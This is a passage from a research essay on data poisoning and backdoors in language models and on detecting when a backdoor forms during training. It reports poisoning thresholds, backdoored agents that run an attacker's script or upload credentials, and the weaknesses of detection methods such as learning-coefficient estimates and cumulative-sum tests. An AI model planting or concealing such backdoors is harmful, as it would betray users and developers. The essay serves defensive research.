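The result was reversed with only 20 poisoned examples, which planted a backdoor when they came at the beginning of training but not at the end. The number of gradient steps can't explain this, since 20 poisoned examples and 20 refusals fill only two batches in either position. The clean training must have made the model harder to poison. Consistent with this, the attack at the end needed fewer poisoned examples when 1,000 clean examples came first instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for the effect.

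The learning rate also changes the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, an attack success rate above 80% required 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. Many training runs lower the learning rate towards the end. When the researchers did this with Llama, poisoned examples placed at the end no longer worked because the last updates were too small. The same poisoned examples can therefore create a backdoor at one point in training but not at another.

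### A backdoor can fade

Further training on clean data weakens a backdoor. In one Pythia experiment, Souly and colleagues trained the checkpoint from step 142,000 on five fully poisoned batches and then on clean data for the remaining 995 steps. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so it dropped about as much between clean steps 10 and 100 as over the remaining 900 or so. The backdoor still worked some of the time at the end.

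The ASR was close to 100% in every run when the poison stopped, but how fast it then fell depended on how the poison had been mixed in. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. A high ASR at one checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of how long the backdoor will last. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero.

The backdoor also became more specific to its trigger during clean training. Right after poisoning, Pythia sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. This soon became rare again, while the response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker gains from poisoning early, because later clean training makes the backdoor harder to notice. A test at the end of training can also miss a backdoor that worked perfectly at an earlier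 checkpoint.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour removed it much faster. When the researchers taught the poisoned Pythia model to answer German questions in English, 2,000 examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 examples brought it below 30%. A defender who didn't know that the backdoor produced German would have no reason to choose those examples.

### Learned before it can be measured

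Some backdoors planted in one stage of training become measurable only in a later stage. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that issue commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's script.

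After pretraining, the attack success rate (ASR) was low because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format in which agents receive requests. The models learned this format from clean examples in the next stage, and the ASR of the 4B model rose to 92.0%. After two more stages of clean training, it was 92.7%. The poison had changed the weights during pretraining, but testing the pretraining checkpoints would have revealed little, even with the right trigger.

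These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command. A model that produced it on 8% of attempts, independently, would score 93%. An 8% rate may be enough for an attacker who gets many chances, but the score is a weak measure of whether the model behaves reliably.

The results also limit how far the figure of 250 documents applies. With a rare string as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents gave the 4B model an ASR of only 1.4%, in a single run. At the same poisoning rate and with the same amount of text, the final ASR for the file-path trigger rose with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. The number of poisoned documents needed may be nearly constant across dataset sizes for one behaviour but much higher for another.

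In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) found a similar threshold when they fine-tuned an agent to upload the user's credentials once the system date reached 2026. Over 161 runs, they varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately and counted a backdoor as installed if its ASR was at least 90%. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, however little clean data it used, and installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

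Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in seed ended with ASRs from 23% to 99.7%, though their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another.

Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can help a backdoor form, which qualifies the idea that only the number of poisoned examples matters. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. The requests for these lists contained the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German, even when it trained on the lists for many more steps. After the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists from requests without that name, the model answered 72% of prompts mentioning Michael in German. Dating such a backdoor from the model's first exposure to the poison would be very misleading,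 since the poison alone had no visible effect.

Other evidence comes only from tests of finished models, so it doesn't show when they learned their triggers. *Gaperon* (2025), which introduces a set of French–English language models, planted harmless language-switching triggers during pretraining and showed each poisoned example once. After training, the 24-billion-parameter model responded to its French and German triggers 99.3% and 99.0% of the time, respectively.

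### What a defender without the trigger would see

Souly and colleagues knew the trigger when they measured their curves. A defender who doesn't know it can only measure curves for ordinary prompts, and in Anthropic's plots these stay low and flat while the backdoor forms. Standard tests don't help either. On eight of them, a poisoned Pythia model's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's.

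*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives an example of a backdoor that ordinary use is unlikely to reveal. A small model answers questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer, but agrees with the user if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:". A tester would have to guess this phrase. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a tester could feasibly try every one-token trigger at a checkpoint, but there are $8 \times 10^{15}$ three-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about 250 years for each checkpoint.

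The average training loss is no substitute. In the 13B run, about 1.6 of every million tokens were poisoned. Suppose the model's loss on each of them fell from 15 to 12 as it learned to expect random tokens after the trigger. The average loss over the whole dataset would fall by

$$0.0000016 \times 3 \approx 0.000005$$

Even in batches that contain poison, the average loss would look normal. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, or 0.08% of a batch of Pythia's size. If ordinary text has a loss of 3, a poisoned document with a loss of 15 raises the batch average by about 0.01. But if the losses of clean documents have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average over 1,024 of them varies by about 0.016 from batch to batch. Someone who logged the loss of every document might notice the gibberish ones. But their loss would be high both before and after the backdoor formed, so it would only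 faintly indicate when that happened.

The loss on clean text reveals even less. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models with and without poison and compared their perplexity on clean text at several checkpoints. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta \approx C\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, while $C$ and $a$ depend on the model and change during training. Halder and colleagues used higher rates than backdoor studies do, and did not measure attack success. If the law also holds at very low rates, the damage to clean text shrinks towards zero as the rate falls. But the gibberish backdoor worked at both 0.0035% and 0.00016%.

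A defender might have a better chance by looking for backdoor behaviour that appears without the exact trigger. Soon after the poisoning, Pythia also responded to phrases similar to the trigger, so a search at that point has more phrases that work to find than a search at the end of training. A defender could also raise the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. At a temperature of 1.2, one of Pallakonda and colleagues' backdoored agents made the malicious upload on about 1.3% of requests without the trigger. They ran this test on finished models, but a developer could repeat it at every checkpoint. The test works only if the tester can recognise the planted behaviour, which is easy with gibberish or an unexpected upload and much harder with, say, a subtle flaw in a program.

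Leakage was also common when the poison outnumbered the clean examples. Of the 27 backdoors that Pallakonda and colleagues installed this way, only seven fired on 2% or less of requests without the trigger, compared with 31 of 36 when there was at least as much clean data as poison. An attacker can avoid this by using less poison, and in pretraining the clean data far outnumbers the poison anyway.

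The weights are available at every checkpoint. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) tests a method called TRACE, which compares the weight changes in a fine-tuning run with those in reference runs. Without backdoored models among the references, its AUROC for backdoors was 0.232, so it usually ranked clean runs as more suspicious than poisoned ones. With 24 backdoored reference runs per base model, the AUROC rose to 0.721. The lowest poisoning rate tested was 1%, about 6,000 times the rate in the 13B model.

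## Do changes in a network's internal structure reveal the moment?

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can learn little from a model's outputs and losses, but learning a backdoor must also change something inside the network, such as the neurons that Gu and colleagues found in their street-sign classifier. If such changes are abrupt, a defender might be able to tell when they happened without knowing what they do.

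*Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme that would make this possible. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism by how it grows from an embryo. The programme would follow a network's structure as it forms, whereas most interpretability research takes apart a finished network. It concentrates on phase transitions, which are short periods of training in which a new structure appears.

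One of the main examples is the induction head. After reading "Mrs Okafor opened the door, and Mrs", a language model should predict "Okafor". A small model can do this with two attention heads, components that pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second uses these records to find what followed "Mrs" last time, and copies it. This mechanism forms within a fairly short part of training.

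The plan is to detect such transitions, find the weights involved and work out what has formed. In the best case, developers could stop a training run when a dangerous capability starts to form. Hoogland and colleagues were not writing about backdoors, but their approach would suit backdoor detection because it needs only the weights and the training data.

### Complexity as a volume

To detect a transition, the defender needs to measure a quantity that changes when structure forms. Hoogland and colleagues take one from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. A model is singular if many different settings of its weights produce the same outputs, as in neural networks. In some networks, for example, doubling one weight and halving the next leaves every output unchanged.

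The main quantity is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define through a volume. Take a set of weights $w^*$ at which the loss has a local minimum. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of all nearby weights whose loss is less than $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks too, in the simplest case as

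$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC. (In other cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.)

Suppose a network has only two weights. If its loss is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the weights with loss below a tolerance $\epsilon$ form a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$, and halving the tolerance halves the area. If the loss is $w_1^2 w_2^4$, then $\lambda = 1/4$, and halving the tolerance removes only 16% of the area. The second loss is much flatter around its minimum, so the weights can vary more while the loss stays low.

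The LLC, $\lambda$, is also roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance halves. For a loss shaped like an ordinary bowl in $d$ dimensions, $\lambda$ is $d/2$. In a neural network it is usually lower, because changing the weights in many directions doesn't affect the loss. A new structure should normally raise the LLC, since it requires particular values for weights that were previously free to vary.

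### Estimating the LLC at a checkpoint

Nobody can compute this volume directly for a network with millions of weights, so Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by sampling. The program starts at a checkpoint and takes many small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a batch of training data, a pull back towards the checkpoint, and random noise. The program records the loss at the weights it visits, and the estimate is

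$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average loss at the visited weights} - \text{loss at the checkpoint}\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. For CIFAR-10, $n/\ln n$ is about 4,620. If the visited weights have an average loss 0.05 above the checkpoint's, the estimated LLC is 231. The cost is roughly that of one training step for every sampling step.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose exact LLC is known from theory. It was accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. No exact value is known for ResNet-18, the image classifier they trained on CIFAR-10, so they used the estimates only to compare similar runs.

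In those comparisons, a higher learning rate, smaller batches and more momentum all lowered the LLC, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. The LLC therefore contains information that the loss doesn't, but a planned change in the learning rate might also shift it during a clean run.

### Why a network might switch suddenly

Singular learning theory describes an idealized Bayesian learner that assigns a probability to every possible set of weights rather than settling on one. Given $n$ examples, the probability of each set is proportional to its prior probability times $e^{-nL}$, where $L$ is its average loss on those examples.

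The total probability of a region of weights depends on its lowest loss and on how many weights come close to that loss. Most of the probability belongs to weights within about $1/n$ of the minimum, and their volume is roughly $n^{-\lambda}$. The region's total is then about $e^{-nL}\,n^{-\lambda}$. Taking the logarithm and reversing the sign gives the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

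The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. With few examples, the second term matters most, so a simple solution can be the most probable despite a higher loss. The first term grows much faster with $n$, so a more accurate but more complex solution can become more probable as $n$ increases.

Chen, Lau and colleagues found such a switch in a network with 18 weights (*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, 2023). The network compresses six numbers into two, then tries to reconstruct all six. It assigns each input an arrow in a plane. In one solution, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six point to the corners of a hexagon.

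Each LLC here is half the number of dimensions that affect the loss. Rotating the hexagon doesn't change the loss, so only 17 of the 18 dimensions count, and its LLC is 8.5. The pentagon has three more dimensions that don't affect the loss, so its LLC is 7.

| | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.06874 | 0.04819 |
| LLC | 7 | 8.5 |
| Free energy at $n = 100$ | 39.1 | 44.0 |
| Free energy at $n = 445$ | 73.3 | 73.3 |
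| Free energy at $n = 1{,}000$ | 117.1 | 106.9 |

The two are equal when the hexagon's advantage in loss pays for its extra complexity:

$$0.02055\,n = 1.5 \ln n$$

which happens at about 445 examples. The switch is fairly sharp. By the same formula, the odds go from ten to one against the hexagon at about 305 examples to ten to one in its favour at about 575.

Chen and colleagues also included a constant for the learner's initial bias toward small weights. The hexagon needs larger weights, so the constant delays the switch until 601 examples. When they sampled from the actual Bayesian distribution, the switch came between 600 and 700 examples.

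The agreement depends on the scale of the loss. The paper's probability model includes a factor of one half that the listed losses leave out. Halving the losses would move the switch from 445 to about 1,010 examples, or from 601 to about 1,320 with the constant. The sampled result fits the losses as listed.

### A rough estimate for poison

The free energy also suggests how much poison a backdoor might need. The following calculation is a heuristic and doesn't come from any of the researchers cited here.

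Compare two solutions that treat clean data equally well, only one of which has the backdoor. Suppose the backdoor lowers the loss on each poisoned example by $g$ and raises the LLC by $\Delta\lambda$. With $m$ poisoned examples among $n$, it lowers the first term of the free energy by $mg$ and raises the second by $\Delta\lambda \ln n$. The backdoored solution is therefore more probable when

$$m > \frac{\Delta\lambda \,\ln n}{g}$$

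The amount of clean data enters this condition only through a logarithm. If $\Delta\lambda$ is 100 and $g$ is 10, the backdoor needs about 138 poisoned examples in a dataset of one million and about 184, a third more, in a dataset of 100 million.

This resembles the finding of Souly and colleagues that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models of very different sizes. The standard training set grew about 22-fold between their smallest and largest models. Assuming 1,000 tokens per document, $\ln n$ rose from 16.3 to 19.4, so the required number of poisoned documents would rise by only 19% if $\Delta\lambda$ and $g$ stayed the same.

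The heuristic may also explain why some backdoors need far more poison than others. A complicated behaviour could have a larger $\Delta\lambda$, and a behaviour to which the clean model already assigns a fairly high probability would have a smaller $g$. But the threshold of 250 documents is not enough on its own to test this, because it is compatible with a $\Delta\lambda$ of about 13 if the backdoor reduces loss by 1 unit per document, or about 13,000 if it reduces loss by 1,000.

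### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The heuristic assumes that training ends up where the Bayesian learner would put most of its probability. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, describe this as a hypothesis with some support, not a theorem. In a review of the proposal by Hoogland and colleagues, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy writes that the two main gaps in the theory are the missing link between Bayesian inference and gradient descent, and the lack of an account of what makes neural networks special among singular models. Exact Bayesian inference takes too much computation to be practical, so real networks must be doing something else.

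In the toy network, the changes during training can differ from the Bayesian switches. When Chen and colleagues trained it by gradient descent, the loss fell in steps and the estimated LLC usually rose at each one. One step led from a square arrangement to the pentagon, which matches a Bayesian switch that the free energy predicts at about 380 examples. But they never saw gradient descent move from the pentagon to the hexagon, even though they trained on 1,000 examples, enough to make the hexagon far more probable.

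Gradient descent moves through the weights in small steps, so a region of high loss between two solutions may stop it from moving from one to the other. Chen and colleagues propose that transitions during training have Bayesian counterparts, but not that every Bayesian transition happens in training. If they are right, more than enough poison to backdoor a Bayesian learner could still fail to backdoor a real network.

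The experiments on language models give stronger reasons for doubt. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models on poisoned data, the order of the data greatly affected the result, which would not happen with a Bayesian learner.

If the heuristic is right, a backdoor should also be very hard to remove with clean data. With the invented values above, 200 poisoned examples would keep the backdoor favourable until the dataset reached about 485 million examples. But in one of their experiments, 100,000 clean examples reduced the ASR to nearly zero.

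The formula itself has further problems. It holds for large $n$ and for examples drawn from one fixed source, so that the poisoning rate stays constant as the dataset grows. If the number of poisoned examples stays constant instead, the rate shrinks towards zero. The formula also leaves out constants, one of which moved the switch by 35% in the toy network. It also treats the clean and backdoored solutions as two separate regions. If a continuous path of low-loss weights connects them, the network might acquire the backdoor without any switch.

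### Would a backdoor stand out in a large model?

Even if a backdoor raises the LLC, the defender still has to notice the increase. In the toy network, the LLC rises from 7 to 8.5, a large change for a network that has learned almost nothing else. A language model learns many other things while it trains on a few hundred poisoned documents, and all of them can affect the LLC.

Rare poison also contributes little to the average loss from which the estimate comes. Suppose that moving away from the checkpoint raises the loss on a poisoned example by $r$ more than on a clean one, that the rise varies between examples with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the program evaluates $S$ randomly chosen examples. The backdoor's contribution to the estimated LLC, relative to the sampling noise, is then

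$$\frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \approx \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{r}{\sigma}\cdot\sqrt{S}$$

The factor $n/\ln n$ multiplies both the signal and the noise, so it cancels. The table applies this to two datasets, with 1,000 sampling steps each and assumed values of $r/\sigma$ that favour the language model.

| | CIFAR-10 | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples | 250 | 250 |
| Training examples | 50,000 | 260 million |
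| Examples evaluated | 128,000 | about 1 million |
| Assumed $r/\sigma$ | 2 | 10 |
| Signal relative to noise | 3.6 | 0.01 |

The backdoor could be visible on CIFAR-10, but in the pretraining set, the million evaluated documents would include about one poisoned document on average, and the signal would be 1% of the noise. For the signal to equal the noise, each checkpoint would need about 11 billion evaluations, over 40 times the number of documents in the training set.

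Real estimates have other errors too. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the LLC for a family of small linear networks whose exact LLC follows from a simple formula. The fitted curve had the right shape, but its coefficients were about 13% to 14% too low. A constant error would matter little when comparing checkpoints, but an error that varied between checkpoints could easily hide a backdoor.

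The definition of the LLC also assumes that the network is at a minimum of the loss, and a checkpoint from the middle of training usually isn't. Chen and colleagues sometimes got negative estimates at arrangements with very many free directions, although a true LLC can't be negative. They could correct these by adjusting the sampler for each arrangement, but they couldn't know in advance which arrangement a training run would reach.

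A defender could restrict the sampling to one part of the network. Wang and Murfet do this by freezing all the weights outside, say, one attention head and measuring how much the loss changes when only that head varies. This could show where a change happened and remove some noise from the rest of the network. But the loss would still be an average over the whole dataset, so poisoned examples would make up just as small a share of it.

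### What researchers have detected so far

The clearest evidence for developmental stages comes from small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Lau and colleagues cite a 2024 follow-up by Hoogland's team, which used the estimated LLC to find transitions as transformers learned to use information from their context. Turning points in the LLC curve divided the training of a language model with 3 million weights into five stages. The model first learned which token tends to follow which, then longer sequences of tokens. It formed the two parts of the induction mechanism in the next two stages and converged in the last.

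The loss curve did not show many of these boundaries, which is encouraging for a defender. But the LLC fell during the third stage, even though the first part of the induction mechanism was forming, and the team couldn't explain why, so a defender can't look only for increases. The team also worked out what each stage meant by using tests for abilities they already knew about, so someone looking for an unknown backdoor might find a boundary without being able to tell what had formed there.

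Wang and Murfet used the theory to control when a structure forms. In a language model of the same size, they measured which tokens in the training data had the most effect on the induction mechanism. Giving these tokens more weight made the mechanism form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

They also trained transformers to judge sequences of brackets. Two rules fit the training data perfectly, one that checks whether the brackets nest properly and one that only counts them. Changing the mix of training examples to raise one rule's LLC changed how many of the trained models used that rule. These predictions came from Bayesian theory but held under gradient descent, which is some evidence that the two are related, at least in small models.

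The evidence on the timing of transitions is weaker. Lakkapragada studied grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data and only much later learns the general rule. He tested whether the change in free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 small networks trained to add numbers modulo 53, 168 grokked. The relationship was in the expected direction, but a straight line fitted the data poorly. In 60 runs of the toy network that Chen and colleagues studied, the direction of the relationship depended on how he identified the transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

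### Looking at one example at a time

The essay *Interpreting Complexity* avoids averaging over the whole dataset. It keeps the same sampling procedure but records the loss separately for each input $x$:

$$\hat\lambda(x) = \frac{n}{\ln n}\Big(\text{average loss on } x \text{ at the visited weights} - \text{loss on } x \text{ at the checkpoint}\Big)$$

A high value means that small changes to the weights make the network's answer for that input much worse. The essay's hypothesis is that memorized inputs have high values because memorization relies on precise weights that help with very little else.

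The first test used handwritten digits, 10% of which had wrong labels. The network had to memorize the mislabelled digits, and they got clearly higher scores than the rest. A simple classifier trained on the full record of each input's losses during sampling separated the two groups with over 95% accuracy. But it needed examples already known to belong to each group, which a defender usually lacks. In a network trained on correctly labelled digits, the score showed no correlation with the loss at the checkpoint, so it isn't just another measure of high loss.

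The essay also reports the same measurement at different stages of training. When the sampler could move far enough from the checkpoint, the scores of the mislabelled digits rose steadily through training, while those of ordinary digits stayed about the same. This result comes closest to showing when a network absorbs bad data, though the steady rise doesn't identify a single moment.

The second test is closer to a backdoor. The model was GPT-Neo, a small language model, fine-tuned on simple children's stories. Among the stories were a few planted texts, called trojans, which paired an opening sentence with an unusual continuation, such as one word repeated ten times or a string of binary digits. After fine-tuning, the inputs listed in the essay had these scores:

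| | Four planted texts | Seven ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 270 to 364 | 170 to 217 |
| Loss before sampling | 4.9 to 10.1 | 4.3 to 6.4 |

Only the scores separate the groups completely, but the test is very small and, according to the essay, simpler methods can also find such odd texts. A model that has memorized a text should have a loss near zero on it, but one of the planted texts had a loss of 10.1, close to the 10.8 that random guessing would give with GPT-Neo's vocabulary. Unless the essay measures loss on an unusual scale, the model may not have memorized that text, in which case the score may have picked out unfamiliar text rather than memorized text.

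A backdoor also differs from a memorized example. In the running CIFAR-10 example, 2,500 images support the same rule linking the white square to "airplane", so the network doesn't need to memorize each one, and the rule may survive small changes to the weights. According to the essay, sampling tends to damage the parts of a network that help with the fewest inputs. Per-example scores might therefore work better when few images are poisoned, whereas ABL fails at low poisoning rates.

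Scoring pretraining data this way would take a lot of compute. In the GPT-Neo experiment, planted texts stood out most after about 100 sampling steps. Scoring every document once per step would take 100 loss computations per document, or about 33 times the compute of the original training run. A defender would have to repeat this for each checkpoint, although scoring only a small set of already suspicious documents would take much less compute.

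None of these experiments tracked the LLC while a network was learning a backdoor. To test this directly, researchers could train two models on the same data, with poison added for only one, and estimate the LLC at every checkpoint. They would know the trigger, so they could also measure the ASR at each checkpoint. The method would work only if the poisoned run's LLC showed a change near the rise in ASR that the clean run's LLC lacked, and if that change were larger than the usual difference between two clean runs.

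### Does a backdoor need a transition at all?

Hoogland and colleagues list several ways in which their programme could fail. Transitions may be too rare, if induction heads form suddenly but almost everything else forms gradually. They may also be so frequent that nobody can pick out the important ones, or so large that each involves most of the network. Or the resulting structures may be so unrelated that understanding them doesn't explain the network as a whole.

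The first possibility is the most serious for backdoor detection. Hoogland and colleagues claim that enough of what a network learns forms in transitions to make them a useful way to organize the study of networks, not that all of it does. Kosoy thinks singular learning theory could help explain how networks generalize whether or not transitions are common, and would put more emphasis on generalization.

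Proponents of the programme have also replied that not every dangerous capability has to show a transition. They consider the ones that do more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, similarly argues in a comment on the proposal that changes between transitions are slow enough for observers to see where a model's behaviour is heading, but that such extrapolation fails at a transition.

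This argument works for behaviour that observers can see. A backdoor stays hidden from anyone who doesn't know the trigger, however slowly the network learns it, so gradual learning gives the defender no extra warning. If a backdoor formed without a transition, the method would have a real gap.

Detection might also come too late. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the proposal, says in its comments that the LLC seemed to show some transitions in the toy network before performance changed. He doesn't know whether the LLC changes early enough to catch a structure when it starts to form. If developers stopped a run after the transition, they would still know which checkpoints to distrust, but the poison would already have shaped the earlier checkpoints.

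A steep curve also doesn't prove that a phase transition happened, because steady growth can produce the same shape. The sudden climb in the curves of Souly and colleagues could have either cause. In the logistic toy model, suppose the logit for the attacker's answer starts at −6 when the trigger is present, and the weight on the trigger grows by 0.005 at every step. If the planted answer has ten tokens, each with probability $p$, the model produces it in full with probability $p^{10}$. This is 0.1% after 1,200 steps, 62% after 1,800 and 83% after 2,000.

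## What if the unwanted behaviour is learned gradually?

A network's weights, internal structure and behaviour can change at different speeds. The weights always change in small steps because the learning rate limits each update, but a steady change in one weight can still cause a steep change in behaviour, as in the logistic toy model.

Behaviour can also look gradual when its parts change abruptly. Suppose a tester tries 300 triggered prompts at each of 30 checkpoints, and ten of them switch from a normal answer to gibberish at each checkpoint. The attack success rate (ASR) rises steadily by 3.3 points per checkpoint, even though each prompt switches abruptly. A network might also quickly form neurons that detect the trigger, while the link from those neurons to the output strengthens slowly. A method that looks for sudden changes could then detect the backdoor from the network's internal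 structure but miss it in the behaviour.

### How a measure creates a jump

In the toy model, the planted answer has ten tokens, so if each token is correct with probability $p$, the whole answer is correct with probability $p^{10}$. The last column of the table uses Hu and colleagues' more lenient measure, which requires only one success in 32 attempts.

| Accuracy per token | Log-probability of the whole answer | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 32 attempts |
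|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.9 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 0.8 | −2.2 | 11% | 97% |
| 0.95 | −0.5 | 60% | 100% |

For the same model, the backdoor seems to appear at different times depending on which of the three measures is used. With one attempt per prompt, most of the rise in ASR comes after the accuracy per token has passed 0.8, whereas with 32 attempts almost all of it comes before. The log-probability also rises mostly early, so someone who knows the trigger and the planted answer could use it to notice the backdoor before the ordinary ASR rises much.

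Researchers have also argued about whether language models gain abilities suddenly or gradually. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Schaeffer and colleagues that abilities that seem to appear suddenly improve smoothly under a continuous measure, though within a narrow range. Rao and colleagues point out that this is harder to check for harmful behaviour, because nobody has a smooth, well-calibrated measure of whether a model behaves well.

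### Adding up small deviations

A defender who compares each checkpoint only with the one before will miss a slow change, because each difference is smaller than the noise. A cumulative-sum test adds the deviations up. Let $x_t$ be how far some measurement at checkpoint $t$ lies above its normal level, in units of its noise (one standard deviation). The test keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - 0.5)$$

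The total starts at zero. The 0.5 is an allowance, which stops small random deviations from accumulating, and the test raises an alarm when the total reaches 5. Ignoring noise, it responds to three kinds of change as follows:

| Change in the measurement | Total first rises above zero | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden step of 2 | 1st checkpoint | 4th checkpoint |
| Drift of 0.05 per checkpoint | 11th checkpoint | 24th checkpoint |
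| Drift that levels off at 0.4 | Never | Never |

After the step change, the total grows by 1.5 at each checkpoint and reaches 6 at the fourth. The drift adds nothing to the total until it exceeds the allowance. When the test raises the alarm, the measurement has moved by only 1.2 noise units, which would be hard to see on a plot. But if the program saves a checkpoint every 1,000 training steps, the alarm comes 24,000 steps after the drift began.

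The usual way to date a change with this test is to go back to the last checkpoint where the total was zero. This works for the step, but for the drift it gives the tenth checkpoint, so a defender who restarted training from there would keep ten checkpoints' worth of unwanted change.

A smaller allowance makes the test more sensitive but causes more false alarms. With an allowance of 0.1, the test would detect the drift at the sixteenth checkpoint instead of the twenty-fourth. But if the noise is normally distributed and independent from one checkpoint to the next, false alarms would come about every 60 checkpoints on average instead of every 940. Even with the larger allowance, a defender who tracks 100 independent quantities would get a false alarm about every nine checkpoints.

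Noise would also eventually make the drift that levels off at 0.4 raise an alarm, because random deviations would push the total to 5 after about 60 checkpoints on average. A single alarm of this kind would look like a false alarm.

### Changes in the training recipe

The test assumes that the defender knows the measurement's normal level, but that level keeps changing during training. Developers raise and lower the learning rate on a schedule and often switch to a different data mixture partway through. Either change can set off the alarm in a clean run. If a new data source moves the measurement by 3 noise units, the total reaches 5 at the second checkpoint after the switch.

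Rao and colleagues saw such a shift when they fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) spiked at both switches, near steps 700 and 1,400, and was lower throughout the safe phase. A detector that looked for spikes would have flagged both switches, even though only the dataset had changed.

The noise can also change. If a smaller batch size doubled the noise and the defender kept using the old unit, false alarms would occur about once every 27 checkpoints instead of once every 940.

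Comparing each checkpoint with the average of the previous ten removes most of the false alarms, because the baseline moves with the run. But it also hides the slow drift. The average lags the current checkpoint by 5.5 checkpoints, so a drift of 0.05 per checkpoint raises the measurement at most 0.275 above the baseline, which is below the allowance.

Another option is to restart the test after every planned change, but poison may arrive with the new data. If an attacker has poisoned a website and the developers add text from that site halfway through training, the restarted test treats the first poisoned checkpoints as normal. A clean run with the same schedule would be a better reference, but it would double the cost of training, and the developers would need to know which data to leave out.

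### A theory of slow separation

Halder and colleagues compared poisoned and clean language models in experiments, and they also propose a theory of how the two training runs diverge. They start from a late checkpoint and treat the loss around it as a bowl that is steep in some directions and almost flat in others. The poisoned data add a small push at every step. The clean data soon balance this push in the steep directions but barely resist it in the flat ones, so the weights keep moving there.

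If the push stays constant, the poisoned run moves away from the clean run along one direction by

$$d(T) = \varepsilon f\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda T}}{\lambda}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the poisoning rate, $f$ is the strength of the push and $\lambda$ is the steepness, or curvature. The training time $T$ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps since the checkpoint, so a step at a tenth of the learning rate counts for a tenth as much. The table shows $d(T)$ for three directions, with $\varepsilon f$ set to 1.

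| Training time | Steep ($\lambda = 1$) | Medium ($\lambda = 0.1$) | Nearly flat ($\lambda = 0.01$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 10 | 63 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 10 | 100 |

The longer training continues, the more the flat directions contribute. Halder and colleagues add up all the directions, weighting each by its effect on the clean loss, and find that the separation grows as

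$$\text{separation} \propto \varepsilon\, T^{\gamma}, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

If $\gamma$ is 0.5, training four times as long doubles the separation. The curve has no sudden step. The two runs also differ at the starting checkpoint, because the poison has already affected earlier training. This inherited difference shrinks as a power of $T$ while the difference from continued training grows, so the runs can move closer together before they move apart.

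The result depends on several assumptions:

- The loss is quadratic around the late checkpoint, so the network stays in one bowl.
- The optimizer's rescaling of each weight's updates stays fixed, and its momentum only changes the unit of time.
- The network has a great many nearly flat directions, whose number follows a power law.
- The poison's influence on these flat directions also follows a power law.

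Some evidence supports the first three. Halder and colleagues cite work in which a quadratic model with fixed rescaling predicted the training loss over stretches of up to 10% of a run. They also found signs of the power law in the curvature of a language model with 168 million weights. They assume without proof that momentum has only this simple effect.

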